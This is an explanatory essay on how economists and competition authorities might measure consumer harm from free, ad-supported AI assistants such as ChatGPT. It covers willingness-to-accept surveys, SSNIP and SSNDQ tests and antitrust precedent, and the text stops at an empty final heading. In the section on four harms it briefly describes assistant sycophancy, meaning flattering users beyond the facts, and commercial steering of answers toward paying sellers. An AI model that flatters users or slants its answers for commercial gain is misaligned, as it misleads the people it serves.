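# Measuring Consumer Harm from Free AI Assistants

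## What free assistants cost their users, and why price cannot show it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, and most people who use one pay nothing for it. On 9 February 2026, the American company OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on the free plan of ChatGPT, the assistant it launched in 2022. A user on that plan can now accept ads below the answers, switch them off and get fewer messages a day, or pay for a plan without ads. The free plan's price is still $0, so it does not reflect the fact that users must now either see ads or accept fewer messages to keep paying nothing.

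Free assistants operate in what economists call a zero-price market, where users pay no money and the provider gets its money from advertising, data, paid upgrades or investors. The free tier of an assistant, which usually has limits on use, can get worse in many ways while its price stays at zero. Regulators and researchers disagree about how to measure this loss, and the details of the offer matter to their disagreement.

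According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear only on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Free users can turn ads off by choosing "Reduce message limits" in the ad settings. They then get fewer messages and may also lose some tools, including image generation and deep research, a mode that searches many sources and writes a report. When they run out of messages, a banner may offer them the choice to upgrade or turn ads back on. Which they choose is a rough sign of what they would give up to avoid ads. Go subscribers do not have the option to accept lower limits instead of ads, although Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported at the launch that they did. They pay $8 a month in the US, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and have to upgrade to Plus to avoid ads. Plus costs $20 a month, according to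 TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT is about to get ads*.

OpenAI quickly extended its American test of ChatGPT ads to eight other regions. It then expanded to most of Europe, as Kitson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*. The European rollout began on Monday 24 August, and Euronews reported in *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) that it was still unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

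The deal may also have improved for free users. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), reports that from 10 August OpenAI lifted the cap on text chats for free users and gave them a newer default model. If that is right, a free user in Europe got more messages and a better model two weeks before the ads arrived, and the price stayed at zero through both changes. The ad-free option, which still has limits, would have become a worse deal by comparison at the same time.

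Most users do not pay. In early December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly audience at about 1.2 billion people and its paying subscribers at more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That leaves about 1.1 billion people a week who use ChatGPT without paying. The share who pay out of their own pocket is smaller, because the new total includes business plans, which February's figure of 50 million left out (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). OpenAI has not published the split.

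### How a free tier pays its way

To survive, a firm that gives a product away has to profit from something else. *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (Newman, 2015) describes the usual ways of doing this. A firm can give away one product and sell another that goes with it, as Apple did when it gave away iTunes and sold songs in its store. It can bring two groups of customers together and charge only one of them, as broadcasters do when they charge advertisers but not audiences. It can give away a basic version and sell a better one. ChatGPT combines advertising with paid upgrades.

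Advertisers bid in an auction, the system weighs their bids by relevance to the conversation, and the winner pays per thousand views or per click, according to Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). At the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported. These rates project a recent period over a full year, so a shopping peak inflates them. They are still small beside the roughly $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026, most of which has to come from subscriptions, business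 customers and developers who pay by use.

Spread over 1.1 billion non-paying users, $2 billion to $3 billion comes to about $2 or $3 per user per year. Go costs $96 a year and Plus $240. The $2 or $3 is what advertisers pay for each user's attention. It doesn't measure the ads' cost to the user, who may value that attention much more than advertisers do, or less.

Users' data makes the ads worth more. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives the example of a free user who asks for help choosing a mattress. The topic, the user's rough location and the type of device determine the ad. Where personalised ads are available and switched on, past chats and saved memories can also affect the choice. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The company says advertisers receive only total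 views and clicks, not the conversations.

Investors cover whatever these sources do not. Estado de Minas' *ChatGPT terá anúncios a partir de 24 de agosto* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described OpenAI as under pressure to find new revenue to pay for its infrastructure and the enormous investments that AI development requires. For a time, investors' money can make a free tier more generous than its income would allow.

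Anthropic has ruled out advertising in its assistant, Claude. It has promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements. Its subscribers, business customers and investors therefore have to pay for free use of Claude. When Qiu and Mei compared the policies of the main assistants in May 2026, they found no disclosed paid placements inside Meta AI's chats, but Meta states that it may use those chats to personalise ads on its other services. Counting only the ads in the chat window would therefore give Claude and Meta AI the same rating.

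### What a price does for a regulator

A competition authority relies on price at almost every stage of a case. A price rise after a merger is a sign that customers have lost out. Customers' reactions to a price rise show which products compete with each other, and therefore where the market ends. A court calculates cartel damages by multiplying the quantity customers bought by the overcharge, which is the difference between the price they paid and the price they would have paid under competition. If the price stays at zero, the overcharge is zero, however many people use the product.

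Market definition shows the difficulty most exactly. The standard tool is the SSNIP test, short for "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price". The analyst imagines a single seller of some narrow group of products, say all AI assistants, and asks whether that seller could profit from a lasting price rise, usually of 5%. If too many customers would leave for something else, the analyst adds that something else (search engines, perhaps) to the group and asks again. The market is the smallest group for which the rise pays. How many departures are too many depends on the seller's margin. With a price rise t and a margin m, both as shares of the original price, the rise pays as long as the share of customers who leave stays below

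t / (t + m)

A product that sells for $10 and costs $6 to supply has a margin of 40%, so a 5% price increase raises profit if fewer than about 11% of customers leave.

Testing how users respond to a 5 per cent price rise does not work when the price is zero. Five per cent of $0 is $0, so the hypothetical seller changes nothing, nobody leaves and the analyst learns nothing. The formula also fails, because it expresses the margin as a share of the price, which requires dividing by zero. And because the seller's income comes from advertisers, a test confined to what users pay misses the advertising revenue the seller loses when a user leaves. Some economists would keep the test but replace the price rise with a fall in quality, a variant called SSNDQ (small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality).

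Another option would be to drop the percentage and imagine a charge of, say, $1 a month. But any charge is an infinite percentage rise over zero, so it is hard to say which one counts as small. People also react differently to a first charge than to other price rises. *Zero as a Special Price*, a 2007 paper by Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, describes this as the zero-price effect. The researchers offered people a fine truffle and an ordinary chocolate at low prices, then cut both prices by the same small amount, which made the ordinary chocolate free. Demand shifted from the truffle to the free chocolate, as if being free were worth something beyond the money saved. In standard theory, no one who had preferred the truffle should switch, because buyers compare value minus price for each chocolate, and an equal cut to both prices leaves the difference between them unchanged.

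The same effect should work in reverse, with the first cent of a charge driving away more people than its size can explain. An analyst who tried the $1 test on AI assistants might then see a mass departure and conclude that assistants compete closely with search engines, reference works and much else. But some of those users would have left because they dislike paying at all, so the analyst would define the market too broadly and underestimate the provider's power over its users. Chocolates are a trivial purchase, so the effect could be a different size for a service that people use every day. Only one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, which fits the zero-price effect but fits just as well with the paid plans not being worth $8 or $20 a month to most people.

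Authorities have missed harm in this way before. After the United States deregulated radio station ownership in 1996, a wave of mergers left many local markets with only one or a few owners. Newman writes that the Department of Justice reviewed hundreds of these deals but never analysed whether they might harm listeners. He cites later research that found they did, through what he calls overcharges of attention, meaning more advertising for the same free programmes. Newman rejects the argument that without prices there is no market for competition law to protect, because users of "free" products pay with information and attention. He adds that American courts have accepted both as sufficient payment to make a contract binding. He treats attention cost, the time and mental effort that users give to advertising in exchange for a service, as a price like any other, except that it is not recorded.

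### Four harms, and the terms for measuring them

Ads are at least visible. Four other ways in which a free assistant can cost its users are harder to see.

Degraded quality means poorer answers or less service for the same use. For example, if a provider moves free users to a smaller model at busy hours without notice, they get more mistakes at the same price. Sycophancy can also harm users, although they may like it. It is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts warrant, such as by calling a weak business plan brilliant.

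Commercial steering is influence on an assistant's answers or questions that benefits a seller or the provider at the user's expense. In the mattress example, leaving a cheaper brand out of the answer because a competitor had paid would be steering, but showing a clearly labeled ad below the answer would not. Qiu and Mei found that the main assistants with ads keep them separate from the answers, but also cite experiments in which people often failed to notice ads embedded in the text. Privacy loss occurs when a provider collects more information about a user, or uses it more widely, than the user would accept if fully informed. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails and later sees ads for boots on Instagram may or may not mind, and may never connect the two.

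To measure these harms in money, economists start from consumer surplus, v − p, where v is the value a user gets from a service and p is the price the user pays. When the price is zero, the surplus equals v, so every harm has to appear as a fall in v, which nobody observes directly. Buying a plan for $8 shows that it is worth at least $8 to the buyer, but using a free service shows only that it is worth the effort of using it.

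Researchers therefore try to elicit one of two figures. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get or keep something, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which the person would give it up. The two can differ widely. Someone might refuse $20 to go without ChatGPT for a month but be unwilling to pay $5 to keep it. Income limits WTP but not WTA, and the zero-price effect may lower WTP further.

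An estimate of harm also depends on the baseline, meaning what the free assistant is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the free version is worth $30 a month to a user before counting the ads, and that the distraction and annoyance of the ads reduce that by $2. She is $28 better off than with no assistant, but $2 worse off than with an earlier version that had no ads. The paid version would be worth $40 to her and cost $20, a surplus of $20, so the free one is still the better deal by $8 despite its poorer answers. If stronger competition would have limited the harm from ads to 50 cents, she has lost $1.50. The earlier version has a weakness as a baseline, because investors may have been paying to keep it free of ads, which could not go on indefinitely.

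These choices have led to four views of how to measure the harm. Some economists would value the whole service against having none, usually by how much users would have to be paid to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA), and they conclude that users gain far more than they lose. Many competition scholars count it as harm when users get a worse deal than a more competitive market would offer, however much they still gain. Researchers who distrust users' choices, because people can misjudge how an assistant affects them, would measure outcomes such as well-being, knowledge and the quality of decisions. Others think regulators should judge whether the provider deceived or exploited its users, rather than try to estimate a total.

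## The view that users gain far more than they lose

Economists who use experiments to estimate the value of free services start with what users gain. An assistant that explains a tax form or drafts a letter may be worth a lot to the person using it, but official statistics record almost none of that value because gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people spend. On this view, a regulator who adds up the harms of free assistants without measuring their benefits has left out half of the calculation. Competition scholars who distrust early intervention reach a similar conclusion. They argue that users who can switch to a rival in seconds are already well protected against a worse deal.

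The economists propose to fill the gap in the statistics with a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which values a good by the consumer surplus it yields instead of what people spend on it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) describe the survey method behind it in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. They asked Americans whether they would give up a whole category of digital services for a year in return for a stated sum. The median valuations for 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps, all of which most people use for free.

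### How the Stanford study values AI tools

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to assistants in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed American users in July 2025 and again in March 2026, when they had 1,908 usable responses from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants. The main question was whether the respondent would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for a month in return for one amount of money, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

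A single yes or no reveals little about one person. Someone who refuses $20 has a willingness to accept (WTA) above $20, and that is all anyone learns. But because chance decided who saw which amount, the share of people accepting each one shows how valuations vary across the whole group. The researchers fitted a logit curve to these shares, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln p)))

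Here β fixes how quickly acceptance climbs as offers grow, and α shifts the whole curve to the left or right. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. The formula gives one half when α + β ln p = 0, so

median WTA = exp(−α/β)

To calculate the mean, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse each amount from $0 to $500. This sum is the area under the demand curve. It equals the mean because a user with a WTA of $80 refuses every offer below $80, and so adds 80 one-dollar steps to the area. A user with a WTA of $2,000 adds only 500 steps, because the sum stops at $500.

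In March 2026 the median was $11.48 a month (the paper's text has $11.40) and the mean was $124.50. Those two figures imply an α of about −1.0 and a β of about 0.41. On that curve, 29% of users would refuse $100 and about 17% would refuse $500, compared with the 12% who refused $500 in the survey. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the cut-off makes their estimate conservative, because some people value the tools at more than $500. But the curve also overstates how many people would refuse the highest offers, which raises the mean. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

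To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

The number of users comes from applying a separate estimate, that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, to the population aged 18 to 64. The resulting total is about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on such tools in 2025. A difficulty with any such total is that it depends on the mean, which a minority of very attached users pulls far above the median.

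The same calculation for July 2025 gives $116 billion, from a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users. The paper reports two medians for that year, $3.39 in its table and $2.27 in its text. The $3.39 figure is the better one to use because it matches the abstract, and it means the median more than tripled in eight months. Of the $56 billion rise in the total, higher valuations account for $31.4 billion, new users for $19.5 billion, and the combined effect of the two for the remaining $5.3 billion.

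The total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford web page that updates the study. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average valuation per user fell slightly. Ads on ChatGPT's free plan during those months could have harmed users and caused the fall, but so could the arrival of new users. Late adopters of a technology often care less about it than early ones, so they would lower the average even if nobody's service had got worse.

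Two details of the survey affect how far its figures apply to free assistants. First, the paper describes a question about giving up "all AI tools", but the wording in its appendix is "any AI tool". Some respondents may have thought they would lose only one assistant, and so asked for less. Second, about a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, sometimes through an employer, whereas Michigan Public (2026) reported that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February. Paying added only $2.90 a month to the median valuation once the researchers had allowed for other characteristics. Frequency of use mattered far more, with regular users' median $36.90 higher than that of infrequent users.

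### Hypothetical answers and real money

Nobody in the Stanford surveys had to give up anything, and nobody received the money on offer. People who know their answer has no consequences may not think hard about it. They may say they would refuse $100 because they like the idea of keeping ChatGPT, but take the money if the offer were real.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this bias remains a concern, but reply that it is probably present in every wave of the survey, so changes over time are more informative than any single level. This reasonably defends the growth from 2025 to 2026 if the bias held steady while millions of new people took up the tools. It is a weaker defence of the $172 billion figure because that figure is a level.

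Other studies have used real payments. In the 2019 work on Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues told respondents that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, paying only after checking that he or she had stayed off Facebook for the month. For Instagram, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asked respondents to accept or refuse each offer in a list of cash offers. It then selected one respondent in 150 and carried out that person's choice on one row of the list, picked at random. These rules give respondents a reason to answer truthfully, because someone who exaggerates her price may miss an offer she would have been glad to take, and someone who understates it may have to quit for less than the service is worth to her.

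People still put a monetary value on free services when their choices have real stakes. The 2019 study found that in 2016 people wanted a median of $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month. Later experiments with other groups of Americans found medians from $49 to $100, so the estimate depends a good deal on whom researchers ask.

No equivalent exists yet for AI tools, but a 2026 trial shows that one is feasible. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of the participants who were assigned to abstain for two weeks and finished the study, 81% complied fully. The trial doesn't yield a WTA curve,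 because it offered only $40 and admitted only people who accepted that amount, but a version that randomly varied the payment would.

Researchers have measured willingness to pay (WTP) for AI with real stakes, and the results complicate the Stanford total. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for an unrestricted AI tool for a teenager's schoolwork. According to ECONtribute's *AI for homework*, about 2,000 parents in the US, Canada and the UK gave a maximum price for a three-month subscription in four scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80% of other young people used such tools. Social forces raised what parents would pay by more than 60%. Part of a subscription's value was therefore protection against falling behind children who already had one. The Stanford question also asks one person to give up AI while everyone else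 keeps using it. If adults feel the same pressure at work, multiplying the answer by 115 million users counts the fear of falling behind as a benefit for every one of them, though that fear would largely vanish if everyone stopped together.

### From a value to a harm

The method can measure harm as well as benefit. If a service gets worse, its users should need less money to give it up, and the fall in WTA measures their loss. Researchers can compare WTA before and after a change, or they can randomly assign users to different versions and survey both groups at the same time. The second design is better because rivals, habits and the mix of users all change over time.

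It is hard to measure how the value of a free service changes over time. The median amount users would accept to give up Facebook (their WTA) fell 22%, from $48.49 in 2016 to $37.76 in 2017. But the margins of error were so wide ($32 to $72 in 2016 and $27 to $52 in 2017) that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not establish whether Facebook had lost value.

Another difficulty is that the Stanford question asks about all AI tools together, so the resulting WTA cannot show one provider's decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT is worth $30 a month to a user and Gemini, her second choice, $28. She uses whichever is better, so she would need $30 to give up both. If ChatGPT then deteriorates until it is worth only $25, she switches to Gemini and would need $28. ChatGPT has lost $5 of value to her, but her answer has fallen by only $2, far too little for a survey of 2,000 people to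 detect. If Gemini had meanwhile improved to $31, her answer would have risen. The WTA would fall noticeably only if the main assistants got worse at the same time, or if many users had no alternative to switch to.

Asking about ChatGPT alone, with Gemini still available, would work better. The same user would need $2 to give up ChatGPT before the decline and nothing after it, so her $2 loss would make up her entire original answer instead of a fifteenth of it. Economists who hold this view can fairly add that she really lost only $2, because switching saved her the other $3.

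Some researchers already estimate the value of individual assistants. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then name the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The bids were hypothetical, but each person made all four, so the gap between two bids estimates in money how much better that person thought one model was than the other. In an experiment listed by the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their plans for trials, American adults choose between imaginary assistants whose performance, access conditions and monthly fees vary at random. If people stay with the better performer until it costs $4 a month more than the alternative, then losing the extra performance is equivalent to losing $4 a month. The registered plan has no results yet.

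### Facebook with and without ads

The best existing model for a study of harm from ads comes from Facebook. Since 2013 the company has randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to a newsfeed without ads, and they stay in that group as long as they have an account. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this experiment to test whether nine years of ads had made Facebook worth less to the people who saw them.

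In spring 2022 they offered users in thirteen countries between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month, with a chance that the offer would be real. They analysed 53,083 responses with the same kind of logit curve as the later AI study. The median WTA was $31.95 among users without ads and $31.04 among users with them. The 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of $3.06 with ads to a gain of $1.25. The ads therefore either bothered users little or brought benefits, such as finding useful products, that made up for the annoyance.

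This randomized experiment strongly supports the view that ads do little harm, but whether the possible loss counts as small depends on what it is compared with. A loss of $3.06, which the experiment does not rule out, would be about a tenth of what Facebook is worth to its median user. It would also be nearly as large as Facebook's average worldwide revenue per user in early 2022, which was $3.18 a month.

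Users with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The experiment cannot show whether they left because the ads irritated them or because they followed an ad to a shop. It also compares one person's feed with and without ads while advertising still pays for the service. Removing ads for everybody would change much more than the feed, including what Facebook could afford to offer.

Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and another had worked there during the research. Nobody could have run the experiment without the company. The median user in each group had been on Facebook for more than eleven years, and the two medians differed by only eleven days. This is some evidence against the worry that people who hated the ads had left before the survey.

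A provider such as OpenAI could run the same experiment by showing no ads to a random group of free users and leaving their message limits unchanged. It would need a very large sample. The Facebook study could reliably detect a difference of about 10%, but with a sample the size of the Stanford survey and answers scattered as widely, the detectable difference would be about 50%. The Facebook result may also not carry over to assistants, because an ad between two friends' posts interrupts someone who is browsing, while an ad under an answer about mattresses reaches someone who has just asked for advice and may be about to buy.

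### Rivals as protection

Competition scholars support this view with an argument that doesn't require estimating users' willingness to accept (WTA). If users can leave easily, a provider that worsens its free tier loses them and the advertising and subscription revenue they would have brought in. How well this protects users depends on whether they actually use rival assistants and switch between them.

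Many users do use several assistants. In the Stanford survey, the average respondent had used 2.6 AI products in the past month. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, though they recruited mainly through technology forums, so their respondents were keener than most. Of the 21 respondents who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. The Stanford researchers also found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as one would expect if the products were close substitutes.

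Awan and his co-authors also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 22% would move to a cheaper plan, 14% would stop using AI tools and 43% would stay as they were. Nobody asked free users what they would do if quality fell, which is the question that matters in a zero-price market.

Payment records suggest more loyalty than the survey answers do. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to track Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Only about 6% of them also paid for Claude. Six months later, 72.5% of those who paid for both were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the rest.

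Habit may be part of the reason. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while people who had switched to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. The first group may be attached to what they know, or the second may be harder to please. Switching could also become harder if assistants remember years of a user's questions, and memory that lasts across conversations was the second most requested feature in the same survey. Most importantly, the threat that users will leave protects them only from losses they notice.

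The quality of free assistants has mostly risen so far. OpenAI reportedly lifted the cap on free text chats two weeks before ads reached Europe. This fits the argument, since a firm that didn't fear rivals would have had less reason to improve its free service, but it is equally consistent with a firm wanting more conversations to place ads beside.

### The cost of intervening too early

If competition is working, a regulator who intervenes may do damage. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) compares authorities that investigate AI companies before any harm has appeared to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that leaders in digital markets often lose their position without government intervention. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the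 iPhone and Android arrived. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

The Facebook example is weaker than it looks because many of the users who left may have moved to Instagram, which Meta also owns. The survey that Barnett cites also found that Instagram's share of teenagers rose from 52% to 62% over the same period. Nokia's fall is a better example, but it depended on a new kind of phone, and the prospect of a similar new product someday does little to help users who are getting a worse deal in the meantime.

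In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) made the more specific argument to the US Justice Department that keeping Google, Meta and other large platforms out of AI, or discouraging them with the threat of legal action, would have shielded the market leader, ChatGPT, from its strongest potential challengers. Authorities feared that the platforms would use their stores of data to dominate AI. Manne and colleagues replied that ChatGPT was well ahead of them even though OpenAI had far less data. Later events support their argument to some extent. By March 2026, 55% of respondents in the Stanford survey were using Google's Gemini, against 81% for ChatGPT. But the same figures also show how quickly an established platform can build a large position in a new market, which was what worried the authorities.

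Manne and his co-authors also warn against defining the market too narrowly. Someone who wants a recipe can ask an assistant, use a search engine or open a cookbook, so an authority that counts only assistants will overstate the provider's power.

The Stanford total strengthens this argument about mistakes. If AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to Americans, a rule that made them 1% less valuable would cost users $1.7 billion a year. But a 1% decline in the tools' quality would cost users as much, and neither the Stanford survey nor the evidence on switching is precise enough to show whether such a decline has happened.

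## The view that harm is a worse deal than competition would give

Many competition scholars would not dismiss a complaint of harm just because users gain a lot from a free assistant. A cartel of bakers cannot defend an overcharge by showing that people value bread at more than its price. These scholars would compare the assistant with what its provider would offer if it had stronger rivals.

To make this comparison without a price, an authority needs some other measure of what users give up. It also needs evidence of how much less they would give up under stronger competition.

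### Attention and data as payment

If users give attention and information in exchange for a service, a provider with market power can take more of both by showing more ads or collecting more data. The best-known example is the American radio mergers, which left listeners with more advertising. No company owned more than 40 stations before the rules changed in 1996, and by 2002 one company owned more than 1,200. In the research that Newman cites, advertising time increased most at times of day when listeners had few close alternatives. This pattern fits market power better than a general advertising boom, although advertisers may also have wanted those hours most.

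Satellite radio makes a useful comparison because its listeners pay a subscription. After Sirius and XM merged in 2008, subscribers sued over an alleged rise in fees and obtained a settlement valued at $193 million. In a 2016 sequel to his first article, Newman argues that broadcast listeners who sat through extra ads suffered the same kind of loss and should also be able to sue for it.

American law makes this difficult, because anyone who sues for antitrust damages must show an injury to their "business or property". Newman relies on a 1979 case about hearing aids, in which the Supreme Court read "property" to include anything of material value that a person owns or possesses. He argues that this covers attention and information when people exchange them for a service. In 2022 a federal judge, Lucy Koh, accepted a similar argument in *Klein v. Meta* when she let Facebook users pursue part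 of their claim. Another court had taken the opposite view in 2007. It held in *KinderStart v. Google* that search was not a market for antitrust purposes because nobody had alleged that users paid for it.

European courts rejected that reasoning as early as 1991, in a case about Germany's public job-placement agency. Germany has since made clear in its competition law that a free service can be a market, according to the national summaries in the OECD's *Quality considerations in the zero-price economy* (2018). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies and advises on them.

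Scholars still disagree about what to call what users give up. Some think there is no real transaction without money, and others regard data and attention as the price. The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018) recommends treating data and attention as aspects of quality, because an hour of attention, unlike a dollar, is not worth the same to buyer and seller. The European Union told the OECD that the label matters little as long as users lose value. It matters more in an American damages claim, where plaintiffs must express their loss in money.

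Business groups doubt that more advertising means a worse deal. BIAC's *Quality considerations in the zero-price economy* (2018), a paper from the body that represents business at the OECD, argues that ads can help people discover products and that a website with too many of them will lose users, and therefore money. If advertisers pay only when someone clicks, irrelevant ads earn nothing. The Facebook experiment, which detected no harm from ads, is consistent with this argument. But the threat of lost revenue only limits how far the service can worsen, so a smaller decline is still possible.

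### The arithmetic of a fall in quality

The SSNDQ test is meant to find that limit by checking whether the only seller of a group of free services could profit from a small but lasting cut in quality.

Suppose the seller earns r dollars a month from each free user, after paying to serve her. The cut adds g dollars for each user who stays, because the seller saves on computing or sells more ads. If a share x of users leaves, the seller's profit per original user goes from r to (1 − x)(r + g). The cut therefore pays as long as

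x < g / (r + g)

With invented numbers, if a free user earns the firm $2 a month and the cut adds $0.20, the cut is profitable unless more than 0.20 / 2.20, or 9.1%, of users leave. The formula is the same as for a price rise, with g as the increase and r as the margin.

Suppose these figures describe ChatGPT, and 12% of its free users would leave after the cut. Profit per original user would fall from $2 to 0.88 × $2.20, or about $1.94, so ChatGPT is not a market by itself. The analyst then considers a single seller that owns both ChatGPT and Gemini. If half of those who leave ChatGPT go to Gemini and earn the seller $2 each there, its profit per original user is $1.94 + (0.06 × $2), or about $2.06. The cut is now profitable, so the two assistants together form a market. The same calculation shows how a merger between them could harm users who pay nothing.

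China's Supreme People's Court endorsed the test in a dispute between two software companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, over free instant messaging. Yet the OECD describes it as "oft-mentioned but rarely applied", mainly because authorities lack the data. A 5% fall in quality is also hard to define. Israel's competition authority could use train speed in place of price when it examined a proposed merger between a bus operator and Jerusalem's light railway, whose fares the state set. Assistants have no single measure like this. A message limit comes closest because messages are easy to count, but accuracy and tone matter too, and users weigh them differently.

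Newman points out that some sellers would have no reason to lower quality even if they had great power over their users. An online radio station saves very little by streaming at 128 kilobits a second instead of 192. In the formula, g is close to zero, so losing even a few users makes the quality cut unprofitable. The test may then find no market where one exists. Such a station would be more likely to use its power to play more ads.

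Newman therefore proposes testing how users respond when they have to give up more for a service. He calls the test SSNIC, for a small but significant and non-transitory increase in costs, meaning the attention or information that users exchange for the service. If two search engines wanted to merge, an authority could ask whether their users would go elsewhere if advertising increased by 5% across the market. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed a similar test based on the burden of advertising in *Blind Spot* (2019). *The Hidden Costs of Free Goods*, by Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld, recommends testing a change in quality when every product in the market is free.

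Newman's test works only if everything else stays the same. Users may not mind 5% more space for ads if each ad appears for less time, or an extra question about themselves if the provider stops asking for something more sensitive. Extra data may also lead to a better product, so the analyst has to assume that quality doesn't improve. If the imagined seller could profit from an increase in either attention or data, the group of services is a market.

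The test works better for ChatGPT's free plan than for some of its rivals. A 5% increase in ads on that plan would mean about one more ad for every 20 that users see now. Claude has no ads to increase by 5%, so the test has the same problem there as it does with a price of zero.

### When a lost user saves money

Both tests assume that the provider loses profit when a user leaves, which was reasonable for most earlier free internet services. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that supplying a web browser to one more person costs almost nothing, whereas every question to an assistant uses computing power and electricity.

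Their running costs make assistants well suited to the SSNDQ test in one respect. Newman recommends the test for products that become much cheaper to supply when their quality falls, and a provider can save money by moving free users to a smaller model. But because of the same costs, the provider can lose money on free users.

Suppose a free user costs $3 a month to serve and brings in $1 from ads, so that r is −$2. A cut in quality saves $0.20 per user. If nobody leaves, the loss per original user falls from $2 to $1.80. If half leave, it falls to $0.90, and if all leave, it falls to zero. The cut therefore saves money however many users leave. The formula gives a limit of −11%, which is meaningless as a share of users. An analyst who trusted the test would conclude that even the least popular assistant was a market by itself, although its users could switch to a rival in seconds.

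A firm gives away a service at a loss because it expects a later return, such as subscriptions or more advertising. The analyst could add the value of that return to r. If it is worth $3 a month per user, r becomes $1 and the limit is 0.20 / 1.20, or 16.7%. If it is worth $2.50, r is only 50 cents and the limit is 28.6%. A small change in the forecast therefore changes the limit a lot, and the provider knows much more about the forecast than the authority does. The provider also has a reason to exaggerate, because the more valuable free users appear to be, the fewer departures it takes to make the cut unprofitable, and the broader the market becomes.

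Averages can also mislead. If nine free users in ten each earn the provider $1 a month, and the tenth, who uploads long documents all day, costs it $6, the average user earns it 30 cents. A tighter message limit would mainly drive away the heavy user, saving the provider $6, but a calculation based on the average would show a loss of 30 cents.

Users may also keep their accounts but use the service less. Someone with several assistants who is annoyed by mattress ads in ChatGPT might take her shopping questions to Gemini and keep using ChatGPT for work. Counting messages would reveal this change, but counting accounts would not. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the discussion on Quality Considerations in the Zero-Price Economy* (2020) suggests that measures of users' attention, the use of several services at once and the pace of product improvements may be more useful than a strict test of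 quality. Assistants look highly competitive on the pace of improvements, since free users have received better models quite often. However, rapid improvement does not prove that users are getting as good a deal as they could, because falling computing costs would allow even a monopolist to improve its service.

### What courts have accepted as proof

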